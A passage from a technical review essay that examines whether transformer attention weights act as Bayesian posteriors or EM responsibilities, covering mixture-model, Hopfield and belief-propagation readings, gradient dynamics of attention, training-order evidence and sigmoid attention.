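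Gabbur and colleagues extend the model to the values. They assume each position also generates a value from a second bell curve, centred on $v_j$, and use EM to find the most probable value for a given query. This normally takes several rounds, because each new estimate of the value changes the responsibilities. If the value curves are extremely wide, the estimate carries no information about the source, so the responsibilities stay the same and a single round gives the ordinary attention output.

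That round does not refit the keys. Gabbur and colleagues added a step that does, moving each key towards the queries for which it has high responsibility. In an image-segmentation network, this raised the overlap between predicted and true regions by about 10 percentage points before users had made any corrections. An ordinary transformer has no such step, so even if the mixture model is right, its attention layers compute responsibilities without fitting the mixture.

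### Averaging values and averaging forecasts

Under this model, the attention output $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ is the posterior mean of the value. This makes it the best estimate of the value under squared error, but not necessarily a good basis for predicting the next token.

The posterior predictive averages the separate forecasts from each source, whereas a transformer averages the value vectors first and then computes a forecast from the result. Chedid points out that these generally give different answers. Suppose two equally probable sources have values of 0 and 6, which later layers use as the log odds of heads. The average value is 3, which gives a forecast of 0.95. The separate forecasts are 0.50 and 0.998, which average to 0.75.

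The two orders agree if each value vector is already a full forecast and no nonlinear step follows. A transformer could learn such values, but its architecture doesn't require it to.

### Connections and energies

Two other derivations reach the same formula without starting from bell curves. Singh and Buckley (2023), in *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference*, treat the tokens as nodes in a graph. Each query node connects to exactly one key node, and all its possible connections are equally probable beforehand. A connection multiplies the joint probability of the two tokens by the exponential of their query–key product. If $\phi$ is the unknown connection and $v(x, \phi)$ is the value it delivers from the tokens $x$, then the attention output is an expectation under the posterior over connections:

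$$\sum_\phi p(\phi \mid x)\, v(x, \phi)$$

This version needs no preference for long keys, because the terms for individual tokens are the same whichever connection is real, and they cancel.

The graph reading also covers mechanisms related to attention. In slot attention, a method for finding objects in images, the softmax runs over a small set of slots that compete to explain each input, much as components do in a mixture model. Singh and Buckley used their theory to design new mechanisms and tested them on toy problems. One mechanism, which lets a head follow two connections in a row, nearly matched two attention layers on a task that a single ordinary layer could not learn. This result shows that the theory is useful for design, but it doesn't test whether ordinary trained transformers infer connections.

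The other derivation comes from Hopfield networks, which store patterns and retrieve one of them from a cue. Ramsauer and colleagues, in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), gave these networks an energy function built on a log-sum-exp. With the query as the cue and the keys as the stored patterns, it is

$$E(q) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_j e^{\beta q^\top k_j} + \frac{1}{2}\lVert q \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

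Without its minus sign, the log-sum-exp term has gradient $\sum_j \alpha_j k_j$, the attention-weighted average of the keys, so the gradient of the whole energy is $q - \sum_j \alpha_j k_j$. As *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) explains, a gradient descent step of size one replaces the query with this average. Setting $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$ and multiplying the average by a value matrix gives transformer attention.

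This energy is also the negative log-likelihood of the query under the Gaussian mixture above, up to scale and a constant. A retrieval step therefore moves the query to a point that is more probable under the mixture, whereas EM holds the data fixed and moves the centres. In the example with keys at 1 and 3, the query moves from 1 to 2.76 and then to 2.99, so the network retrieves the second pattern even though the query started exactly at the first.

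According to *Attractor Memory for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), repeated steps converge to a stationary point of the energy, but this result doesn't extend to a stack of transformer layers. *Energy Transformer* (2023) points out that the stored patterns have to stay constant between steps, whereas a transformer computes new keys in every layer. Singh and Buckley add that Hopfield retrieval does not allow an arbitrary value matrix, so a transformer's output is generally not a step down this energy.

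### When does the reading have content?

Singh and Buckley's derivation uses the fact that the posterior over a discrete latent variable is always a softmax of log joint probabilities. Conversely, any softmax can be read as a posterior, as was the case for the softmax at the output. If every position has the same prior and a likelihood equal to its attention weight, the posterior equals the attention weights, even in a head with random parameters.

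Interpreting attention weights as posterior probabilities is therefore informative about a network only if the assumed model generated the data. This is easy to check in principle for the Gaussian mixture, because it predicts how the queries are distributed. In a head with $d_k = 64$, each of the 64 entries has variance 8, so the queries should have an average squared length of at least 512, or a root-mean-square length of at least about 23. The scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant for queries whose entries have a typical size of about 1, which gives a length of about 8.

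A defender could fix this by centring the bell curves on $k_j/8$ and using a variance of 1. The attention weights would stay the same, but the prior odds favouring a key of length 10 over one of length 8 would fall from 9.5:1 to about 1.3:1. We can't tell from the weights alone which prior is correct, or whether there is one.

Another problem is that the mixture's latent variable is a position in the sequence, so even a perfect posterior over positions would not give the network's probabilities for which coin someone drew.

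The mixture reading would be easiest to test on a task where a position is the hidden source. A sequence could list several cue–answer pairs and end with a noisy copy of one cue. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that each pair is the source, and researchers could compare these probabilities with the attention weights. Agarwal and colleagues ran a version with 16 pairs and no noise, and their transformer answered every question correctly. Without noise, the correct posterior puts all its probability on one pair, so the result can't distinguish Bayesian inference from lookup.

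None of the derivations above includes a test like this on trained heads. Chedid also cautions that their assumptions may not hold for such heads.

### Other places for the inference

Some researchers accept that a forward pass performs inference but don't treat the attention weights as posterior probabilities.

**Attention gathers and the MLP updates.** Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, compares a transformer with belief propagation, an algorithm in which the nodes of a graph repeatedly update their probabilities using those of their neighbours. Attention copies two neighbours' beliefs, $m_0$ and $m_1$, to a node, and the MLP combines them:

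$$\text{new belief} = \sigma\big(w_0 \operatorname{logit}(m_0) + w_1 \operatorname{logit}(m_1) + b\big)$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(m) = \log \frac{m}{1-m}$ is the log odds, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ converts log odds back to a probability. With both weights equal to 1 and $b = 0$, this is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence. Two beliefs of 0.8 combine to give 0.94, the same posterior as after two heads from a coin whose bias is either 0.2 or 0.8. In this scheme, an attention weight selects which belief to read.

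Coppola proves that every transformer with sigmoid MLPs performs a weighted form of belief propagation, whatever its parameters. The objection to the mixture reading applies here too, because the theorem also covers random networks. For example, with $w_0 = -1$ and $w_1 = 0$, two beliefs of 0.8 give a new belief of 0.2, which is not a sensible update.

He also proves that a sigmoid transformer gives exact posteriors for all inputs only if both weights are 1 and $b$ is 0. When he trained networks from scratch, their beliefs on new graphs matched the exact posteriors to three decimal places. Most transformers use activation functions other than the sigmoid in their MLPs, so the proofs don't apply to them directly.

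Hard EM replaces the responsibilities with a single best guess for each latent variable. *Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models* (Fu, 2026) interprets each layer's forward pass as an E-step that updates these guesses, and the change of parameters from one layer to the next as an implicit M-step.

In Fu's derivation, each position gives a best estimate of the same latent variable, and attention averages these estimates, weighted by precision, the inverse of variance. Suppose one thermometer reads 10 degrees with a precision of 4 and another reads 20 with a precision of 1. The best combined estimate is 12, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. These weights are the thermometers' relative precisions, not the probabilities that each is right, since both are noisy measurements of one temperature. The same attention formula can therefore come from a fully probabilistic model in which the weights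 are not posterior probabilities.

The EM part of the account is weaker. Fu's E-step uses a posterior that depends on the correct label, which the network doesn't have during a forward pass. An M-step would also choose the next layer's parameters using the current guesses, but a trained network uses the same parameters for every sequence. Fu responds by counting the attention pattern, which does depend on the input, as generated parameters, but this makes it harder to see what the pattern maximises.

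Fu's evidence comes from clustering the final vectors of four text-encoding models. Words that form a phrase, such as "cleaned up", usually landed in the same cluster. This is compatible with the theory, but almost any account of a good text encoder would predict it.

In Feder and Urbanke's hypothesis, attention collects counts that are sufficient statistics, meaning that they preserve everything in the sequence relevant to the forecast. Their simplest example is a Markov chain in which every row of transition probabilities is equally likely. Suppose the possible tokens are A, B and C, and the current token, A, has appeared four times before, followed by B three times and by C once. An attention head can give equal weight to the four tokens that followed A, which produces frequencies of 0, 0.75 and 0.25 for A, B and C. The Bayesian forecast adds one to each count, giving 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7.

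The MLP also needs the number of occurrences. With 30 Bs and 10 Cs instead of 3 and 1, the frequencies would be the same, but the forecast for B would rise from 0.57 to 0.72. A head can supply the number by also attending to the start of the sequence. If the start gets the same score as each match, its weight is 0.2 with four matches and 0.024 with forty. Feder and Urbanke note that Edelman and colleagues observed this kind of mechanism in transformers trained on such chains.

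The coin example is even simpler because attention can weight all the tosses equally. After three heads, each toss has an attention weight of one third, while the posterior probability that a coin from the original bag is the weighted one is 0.80. The attention weights depend only on the number of tosses, and the value vectors carry the evidence from each toss.

### Keys and values in the wind tunnels

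Agarwal and colleagues looked inside their trained networks and concluded that attention mainly routes information, while the MLPs do most of the numerical updating. This is close to Coppola's conclusion and to Feder and Urbanke's. Some of the measurements Agarwal and colleagues made are less informative than they appear.

They report that the first layer's keys are nearly orthogonal, which would let a query match one token without matching the others. In the pairing network, the average absolute cosine between different keys was 0.052, compared with a reported baseline of 0.082 for random vectors with 192 entries. That baseline looks too high, because the average for random directions in $d$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or 0.058 when $d = 192$. The measured average is about 10% below 0.058, rather than the 37% below chance that the reported baseline implies. In the hidden Markov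 network, whose vectors have 256 entries, the keys were slightly less orthogonal than random ones, with an average of 0.061 compared with 0.050 expected by chance.

Even perfectly orthogonal keys would fit a lookup table as well as a mixture with distinct components, so they would not favour either account. The keys also belong to individual tokens, whereas a hypothesis in this task is a complete pairing, so they aren't keys for hypotheses in the usual sense.

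The researchers also found that queries in deeper layers match fewer keys, which they interpret as attention focusing on the hypotheses that are still possible. This is hard to reconcile with the task. A head can attend only to positions already in the sequence, and the outputs that are still possible have not yet appeared there as outputs. To predict the output for a new input, the network has to find the outputs already used in earlier pairs. Attention that did this would give the most weight to outputs with a posterior probability of zero.

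By the end of training, the attention outputs in the pairing network lay along a smooth curve, ordered by the entropy of the correct posterior. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a representation of uncertainty. But for new inputs in this task, the correct entropy depends only on how many pairs have appeared, so outputs ordered by entropy are also ordered by position. The network receives a learned vector for each position, so it could produce the same curve without representing any belief. It doesn't need to represent the entropy either, because dividing the probability equally among the unused outputs gives the correct entropy.

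### Ablations and probes

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a network and measure how much worse it performs. Removing one first-layer head from the pairing network damaged its forecasts far more than removing any other head. Many later heads were partly redundant. The network evidently depends on information that this first-layer head moves, but that would be true under any of the accounts.

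Removing any whole layer raised the entropy error more than tenfold. The intact network's error was only 0.003 bits, so the error after removal could still be as low as about 0.03 bits. Each ablation removed a layer's attention and MLP together, so these results can't show which of them did the inference.

In a more specific experiment on the hidden Markov task, Agarwal and colleagues trained a second network without attention in the top two of its nine layers, but kept the MLPs in those layers.

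| Observations | Full network, error in bits | No late attention, error in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 | 0.00157 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

At the training length, the second network's error was 21 times larger but still tiny, so late attention isn't necessary for accurate forecasts at that length. On longer sequences, its error averaged 1.79 bits. The highest possible entropy over five outcomes is 2.32 bits, so an error that large leaves little useful information about uncertainty.

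The researchers conclude that late attention keeps the recursive belief update stable, but it may instead compensate for unfamiliar positions. The networks learn a separate vector for each position, and training on 20 observations never adjusts the vectors for later positions. The result at the training length mildly favours accounts in which MLPs can finish an update once earlier attention has gathered the evidence. The failure on longer sequences shows that attention matters there, but not that its weights are probabilities.

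The most direct evidence about the MLPs comes from probes, which are simple models trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. The researchers fitted a linear probe for the posterior entropy to the activations before each attention step or MLP, then applied the same probe to the activations afterwards. They report that the MLPs reduced the probe's error the most. This supports the divisions of labour described by Coppola and by Feder and Urbanke over the mixture reading.

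This support is fairly weak, though. The paper describes the measure inconsistently, first counting negative changes as improvements and then positive ones. Attention could also write useful information in a form that the old probe can't read, which would make its contribution look small. And if the probes were fitted on the pairing task, they could have predicted the entropy from the position alone.

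### Constrained belief updating

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, by Piotrowski and colleagues, gives the clearest account of what attention weights do in a trained network. They studied hidden Markov models with three hidden states and three tokens, where each state is most likely to emit a particular token.

Exact Bayesian updating is recursive, and a single attention layer can't carry out the chain of steps because it processes all positions in parallel. The researchers proposed that it instead starts from the long-run probabilities of the states and adds a separate correction for every token seen so far:

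$$P(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[P(S_d \mid z_s) - P(S_d)\big]$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Each correction is what Bayes' rule would give if that token were the only evidence. Older tokens are weaker evidence about the current state, so their corrections are smaller. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, a correction is multiplied by $1 - 3x$ at each step.

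In this example, $x = 0.15$, which gives a factor of 0.55, and each state emits its most likely token with probability 0.6 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.2. The table gives the belief, after a run of As, in the state whose most likely token is A.

| Number of As | Constrained update | Exact Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 0.827 | 0.788 |
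| 4 | 0.872 | 0.808 |

The constrained update becomes overconfident because it accounts for each token separately, even though the second A is less surprising after the first. If the states emitted their preferred tokens with probability 0.9, the sum would exceed 1 after two As, so it could not be a probability.

The trained networks closely followed this scheme. With $x = 0.15$, attention weights fell off with distance at about the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens had appeared. The value vectors formed three clusters, one for each token, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state. Attention added these vectors, and the MLP transformed the sum into something close to the exact Bayesian belief.

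This result counts against the mixture reading for these heads. A posterior over positions should change with the evidence, but these weights barely depend on the tokens. They measure how much information an old observation still carries about the present, which depends on how quickly the influence of the past fades. The evidence enters through the value vectors, as in Feder and Urbanke's account, and the MLP completes the update, as in Coppola's. But the sum that reaches the MLP contains more than raw counts, because each value vector already represents a partial Bayesian update.

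The theory also suggests a reason to use several heads. If $x$ is greater than one third, $1 - 3x$ is negative and the corrections alternate in sign from one step to the next. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head with a fixed value vector for each token can't produce this pattern. Piotrowski and colleagues show that several heads can produce it by adding their outputs. Their main analysis covers single-layer networks. They found that in deeper networks, later layers refine the constrained beliefs.

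## Does training an attention layer work like fitting a mixture model?

Training an attention layer resembles fitting a mixture model with EM in one way. The correction to each value vector is weighted by the attention it receives, much as EM weights each data point by a component's responsibility for it when refitting that component. But the corrections are errors passed back from later layers, not data points, so the layer usually isn't fitting a distribution and EM's guarantees don't apply.

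### The two gradient laws

In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra derive two formulas for the gradients of an attention head. As before, the head's output at position $i$ is $g_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Later layers turn this output into a forecast with loss $L$. The vector $u_i = \partial L/\partial g_i$ describes how a small change in the output would change the loss.

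The value $v_j$ enters $g_i$ multiplied by $\alpha_{ij}$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, u_i$$

Every position that attends to $j$ sends back its error, scaled by how much it attended.

The formula for the scores takes one more step. Raising the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ by a tiny amount adds that amount of $v_j$ to the output, which changes the loss in proportion to $b_{ij} = u_i^\top v_j$. Agarwal and colleagues call $b_{ij}$ the compatibility. A softmax can't raise one weight alone, however. Raising the score $s_{ij}$ increases $\alpha_{ij}$ at the rate $\alpha_{ij}(1-\alpha_{ij})$ and lowers every other weight $\alpha_{ik}$ at the rate $\alpha_{ij}\alpha_{ik}$. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

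$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\Big(b_{ij} - \sum_k \alpha_{ik} b_{ik}\Big)$$

The sum on the right is the average compatibility, weighted by attention. In this example, one position attends to three others:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Compatibility | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Compatibility minus the average of 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
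| Score gradient | 0.35 | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| Weight after a gradient step of size one | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The last row assumes that training can change the scores directly. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so attention shifts from position 1 to the other two. Position 2 gains attention because adding more of its value would leave the loss unchanged, while adding more of the average value would raise it. The three gradients always sum to zero, so the rule only redistributes attention.

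The sign is easy to get wrong because useful values have low compatibility. The first version of the paper concludes that attention moves towards "above-average values". A later version specifies that these are the values with below-average compatibility.

### How routing and values reinforce each other

Suppose all three compatibilities are zero and the attention weights are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The score gradients are zero, but the values still change. If $u_i$ has length one and stays fixed, a step of size one lowers the compatibilities to −0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, because the most attended value receives the largest correction. The average is now −0.38 and the score gradients are −0.06, 0.024 and 0.036. Position 1 therefore gains attention, and its value will receive a larger share of the next correction.

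This is the feedback loop that Agarwal and colleagues describe, in which a head's routing (where it attends) and its values specialise together. The loop doesn't always favour the position that starts with the most attention. In the table, position 1 had half the attention and lost some because its value was harmful. The loop also slows as the forecasts improve, since both laws contain $u_i$, which shrinks with the error.

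Under the same formulas, routing can settle while values keep changing. Score gradients approach zero when the attended values are equally useful, or when one position has nearly all the attention. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the compatibilities from the table, the largest score gradient falls from 0.35 to about 0.03, while the first value's share of the error rises from 0.5 to 0.98. Agarwal and colleagues report that attention often stabilises early in training while values continue to be refined, and they liken this to an E-step followed by a slower M-step.

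EM doesn't usually work on two timescales, though. It recomputes the responsibilities after every M-step, so they normally stop changing only when the components do. If the components are very far apart, the responsibilities can reach 0 or 1 early, but then a single M-step moves each centre to its final position. Long, gradual refinement under fixed assignments is typical of gradient descent.

### Comparing each step with EM

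EM computes responsibilities using the observed data point, whereas the network computes attention weights without the correct token. Attention weights are therefore at best prior probabilities, like the gate's weights in a mixture of experts.

The M-step moves a bell curve's centre to a weighted average of data points. An attention value has no data point to match and instead moves along a weighted sum of error vectors. Agarwal and colleagues write that values move towards the queries that use them, but this can't be literally true in their Markov-chain experiment because queries there have 10 entries and values have 15.

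The components of a mixture are also parameters that persist from one data point to the next. A value is the product $W_V x_j$, which the network recomputes for every sequence. Oursland therefore identifies the matrix $W_V$ as the lasting object, with gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_V} = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, u_i\, x_j^\top$$

He describes this as an M-step for the function that generates the components. But all positions share this function, so a correction to one value also changes others. Suppose all the attention goes to position 1, and the inputs at positions 1 and 2 are vectors of length one with a dot product of 0.8. The value at position 2 then receives 80% of the correction that position 1 receives, despite getting no attention. In EM for an ordinary mixture, a point has no effect on a component with zero responsibility for it.

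Finally, Neal and Hinton's function $F$ can be used to prove that EM never lowers the likelihood, but nobody has derived a counterpart for attention. A small enough gradient step does lower the loss on the examples it uses, but this holds for any smooth loss. Agarwal and colleagues disclaim any guarantee like EM's and call the analogy "structural rather than variational". Oursland agrees about attention inside a network, but keeps the stronger reading for the loss at the output, where the gradient with respect to each distance is a responsibility, up to sign and the effect of the label.

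The abstract of the paper's first version describes attention weights as implementing an E-step and values an M-step, while the revised text, which Oursland quotes, offers EM as "an interpretive framework". The evidence fits the second wording better. However, one revision still concludes that networks without content-based routing cannot implement the E-step and therefore cannot develop Bayesian geometry. An interpretive framework is too weak to support that conclusion.

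### When the comparison is exact

The analogy becomes exact if each value vector is already a full forecast and the network outputs their weighted average without further processing. If position $j$ gives the correct token probability $p_j$, the forecast for that token is $\bar p = \sum_j \alpha_j p_j$. Under log loss, the score law becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j - r_j, \qquad r_j = \frac{\alpha_j p_j}{\bar p}$$

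Here $r_j$ is the posterior probability that position $j$ was the source, given the correct token. If two positions receive equal attention and give the correct token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the posteriors are also 0.8 and 0.2, and the gradients are −0.3 and 0.3. Training moves the attention weights from the prior towards the posterior, as fitting a mixture model does. The correction to each position's log-probability for the token is also weighted by $r_j$.

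An ordinary transformer loses this property because further layers and an output softmax process the average. So whether training attention fits a mixture depends on the loss and on what follows the attention head. *Attention-based clustering* (2025) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that simplified attention layers trained on data from a mixture recover its hidden structure. This shows that attention can learn to cluster when clustering is the task, but next-token prediction is a quite different task.

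### The laws hold for every loss

The derivation of the two laws does not depend on the form of the loss. Cross-entropy affects them only through $u_i$, which can be computed for any other differentiable loss. Oursland makes the same point and adds that the laws hold for any softmax module inside a network.

These laws describe how an attention head passes on a correction that is determined by the loss. The same laws would hold in a network trained on absolute error, which should not learn the posterior predictive. They therefore can't explain why cross-entropy in particular would produce Bayesian behaviour.

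### A toy run on random targets

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the theory with a single attention head that has no residual connection. In the smaller simulation, each of the sequence's five positions has a random input and a random target from three classes. Over about 100 steps, the loss fell smoothly and attention became more concentrated. By the end, 68% of one query's attention was on a single position.

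Because the targets are random, the network has nothing to infer. The correct forecast for new data would be one third for each class, so the network could lower its loss only by fitting these particular labels. The run does illustrate the gradient laws, but it also shows that attention can sharpen when there is no posterior for it to represent. That weakens the case for treating sharper attention as a sign of Bayesian inference elsewhere.

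The researchers also report that the value vectors moved coherently in a low-dimensional subspace, with an emerging manifold structure. But each value vector had only two entries, so it could move only in a plane.

### The sticky Markov chain

The larger simulation uses a sequence of 2,000 symbols from an alphabet of eight. The chain is "sticky" because each symbol repeats with probability 0.3. At each position, the input is a noisy vector representing the previous symbol, and the head predicts the current one. Agarwal and colleagues compare plain gradient descent with an EM-like schedule that repeatedly computes attention weights and errors, updates the values, and takes a small gradient step on the other weights.

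The EM-like schedule updates the values with the ordinary gradient, at a learning rate ten times higher. The experiment therefore compares two learning-rate settings. Neither includes a true M-step, which would refit the values completely while attention stays fixed.

Different versions of the paper give different results. In one, the EM-like schedule was 2.3 times faster and finished with a loss of 1.970, compared with 2.058 for plain gradient descent. The plain network's forecasts had an average entropy of 2.077. A uniform forecast over eight symbols has an entropy of 3 bits, or $\ln 8 \approx 2.079$ nats, so these figures must be in nats and the plain network was still guessing almost uniformly. Its loss was only 0.021 nats better than a uniform guess. The EM-like schedule's improvement of 0.109 nats was larger but still small.

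The likely reason is that the head must attend to its own position to use the latest input. Attention spread over hundreds of positions blends their inputs together, and the best forecast from such a blend is close to the long-run frequency of each symbol, which is one eighth. A higher value learning rate could help the network leave this state for reasons unrelated to EM. Several controls would help to find out:

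- plain gradient descent with all the learning rates raised tenfold
- a tenfold increase for queries and keys instead of values
- the best learning rate for each method, chosen separately
- repeated runs from different random starting points

If the first control closed the gap, the result would show only that the original learning rate was too low.

Another version reports a closer contest after 1,000 steps:

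| | EM-like schedule | Plain gradient descent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats) | 1.896 | 1.918 | 1.883 |
| Accuracy | 26.9% | 26.75% | 30% |

The best accuracy comes from always guessing that the symbol repeats. The minimum loss is correct if the chain moves to other symbols with probability inversely proportional to their distance around a circle. The paper says "proportional" at one point, but it also says that nearby symbols are more likely. The EM-like schedule had closed 93% of the 0.196-nat gap between the loss from a uniform guess and the minimum, and plain gradient descent had closed 82%.

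Agarwal and colleagues write that both methods converge to the same solution. In this version, however, the two networks had similar losses but made noticeably different forecasts. The KL divergence between their forecasts was 0.102 nats, which is larger than either network's excess loss over the minimum (0.013 and 0.034 nats).

Even with better controls, this task would be a weak test of the mixture account. The latest input nearly identifies the previous symbol, and in a first-order chain that is all the network needs. The ideal head always attends to its own position, so its weights have no uncertain assignment to represent.

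### Do values or attention patterns learn first?

Whether routing settles early depends on how the weights are initialized. The score law contains the product of an error and a value, so if the values start near zero, the score gradients do too. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (2023) describes a further obstacle to early routing. The gradient for the key matrix contains the query matrix, which also starts near zero, whereas the gradient for the value matrix contains the attention weights, which sum to one however small the parameters are. As expected, a four-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia from near-zero weights learned in two stages, with the values changing first.

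Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, prove a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer doing binary classification. In their model, the loss depends on the value and feed-forward matrices through a product of three small factors, and on the query and key matrices through a product of five. If every factor is 0.01, the products are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-10}$. The query and key matrices therefore hardly change until the other matrices have grown.

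Chen and Luo saw the same order in a synthetic task and in a two-layer transformer trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The loss fell quickly while the query and key matrices barely changed, then reached a plateau, during which those matrices began to change. This order is the reverse of one in which routing settles early and values settle late. The language model had no layer normalisation, which most transformers use to keep activations at a steady scale, so ordinary training may behave differently.

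Dependencies between layers can also delay routing. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it, using information that a head in a previous layer has moved. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) analyses such a task theoretically. In its analysis, the model learns the first layer's keys after the second layer's output and key matrices, because the first layer's routing isn't useful until the second layer can use the result.

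### Evidence from full training runs

Public checkpoints, which are copies of a language model saved during training, offer some support for early routing. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracks heads in two Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. In both, one head's attention to the previous token jumped from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, within the first 1% of the 143,000 training steps.

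*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows heads that attend to the second mention of something in the text. It also projects each head's output onto one direction to measure how strongly the head writes in that direction.

| Model and checkpoint | Attention to second mention | Output projection |
|---|---|---|
| 160M, step 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 160M, step 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 160M, step 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
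| 160M, end | 0.934 | −6.220 |
| 410M, step 3,000 | 0.722 | −0.246 |
| 410M, end | 0.336 | −2.105 |

The smaller model fits the two-timescale account quite well. Between step 3,000 and the end of training, attention rose by a tenth while the projection grew more than fourfold, so most of the later growth must have come from something other than attention. In the larger model, the projection grew almost ninefold while attention fell by more than half, so the output kept strengthening but the routing had not settled. The researchers chose these heads for their behaviour in the finished models, so the heads may not be typical.

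Other measurements show no consistent order. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), the weights of later layers grew most during training, especially the query and key matrices. This growth doesn't necessarily change where a head attends, but it hardly suggests that routing parameters finish first. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports that attention entropy fluctuated early and then often stabilised or fell. Larger changes in attention were concentrated in a few heads, which varied with the grammatical rule the model was learning.

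Early trends may not last either. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026) compares how many directions queries and keys effectively occupy. The difference grew steadily in small models. In GPT-2 small, it rose sharply within the first few per cent of training but did not keep growing through the rest of training.

None of these measurements includes the compatibilities $b_{ij}$, which would show directly whether attention stops changing because the attended values have become equally useful. Agarwal and colleagues suggest tracking them in large models as future work.

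### What happens if attention stops learning?

Fixing a head's attention weights partway through training can test whether its values keep improving under fixed routing. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) did this to some heads of a 124-million-parameter language model halfway through training. They replaced each head's attention weights with its average attention pattern over a set of sample texts, while the value and output matrices continued to train.

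Fixing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (the exponential of the log loss in nats) by 0.77%, which adds about 0.011 bits per token to the log loss. Fixing half raised perplexity by 2.49%. In a model with a billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% and 2.03%.

When Li and colleagues fixed a quarter of the heads at some point between 25% and 60% of the way through training, perplexity rose by about 0.7%, compared with 8.2% when they did it after training had finished. The rest of the network can evidently adapt to fixed routing if training continues long enough. Of the 36 heads that qualified for replacement a quarter of the way through training, 30 or 31 still qualified at the midpoint.

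This result supports early routing for some heads, but not the idea that their weights are responsibilities. A responsibility should vary with the evidence, and Li and colleagues selected the heads whose attention varied least between texts. Most of these heads spread their attention widely and depended mainly on position. Fixing half of the heads raised perplexity by 2.50% when they were selected this way and by 3.63% when they were chosen at random.

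In a more drastic experiment, *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) trained transformers with the query and key matrices, which control routing, frozen at their random initial values. These models came surprisingly close to standard transformers at language modelling and still formed induction heads, but they did worse on harder retrieval tasks. Their attention still depended on the text, and it could improve as earlier layers learned to supply better inputs to the fixed matrices. A variant whose attention ignored the input performed notably worse.

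Attention can route information usefully even when the score gradients don't train the query and key matrices. The rest of the network can adapt to a random matching rule, as long as the rule depends on the input. This is a problem for any account in which the advantage rule acts mainly through those matrices, although the other weights still receive gradients through the scores.

### Attention without competition

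Sigmoid attention removes the competition between components that Oursland requires for implicit EM. It replaces the softmax with $w_{ij} = 1/(1+e^{-s_{ij}})$, computed separately for each position, so the weights need not sum to one. *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) explains that without a shared denominator, increasing one position's weight doesn't reduce another's.

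The value law survives this change, with $w_{ij}$ in place of $\alpha_{ij}$, but the score law becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = w_{ij}(1-w_{ij})\, b_{ij}$$

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and compatibilities of 1, 0 and −1, the gradients are 0.25, 0 and −0.16. They no longer sum to zero, and position 2 doesn't gain from being better than average. Each value still receives error in proportion to its weight, so this property doesn't depend on the weights being posterior probabilities.

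*Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) compares sigmoid and softmax attention in language models with a billion parameters and the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. The sigmoid model matched or beat the softmax model on most benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, and it processed more tokens per second.

Sigmoid attention may be more stable too. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) describes a stress test on single-cell biology models with 160 million parameters, trained without gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. The softmax model's loss fell from about 10 to 3 over 40,000 steps, but training then diverged and never recovered, with attention scores reaching about $2 \times 10^8$. The sigmoid model completed all 80,000 steps. The experiment didn't measure whether the highest-scoring values were also the most useful,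 so it doesn't show whether the feedback loop caused the divergence.

These results show that a model can be capable without competition between positions, but they leave open whether a Bayesian model needs it, because nobody knows the exact posterior for benchmark questions or cell data. Training sigmoid and softmax transformers on the same wind tunnel would be a better test. If both matched the posterior predictive equally well, then matching it would not require attention weights that sum to one.

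Linear attention separates the ingredients further. In its simplest form, it uses the query–key products themselves as weights, so the score gradient is just $b_{ij}$. Other forms make the weights positive and divide them by their sum. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight before division, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{b_{ij} - \bar b_i}{\sum_k a_{ik}}$$

where $\bar b_i$ is the weighted average compatibility. Normalisation alone therefore produces the comparison with the average, and the exponential in softmax adds the factor $\alpha_{ij}$. A network can also do without attention entirely. Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state, comes close to the Bayesian forecast on the hidden Markov task with no softmax over positions.

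## Why do some networks trained on the same loss fail to become Bayesian?

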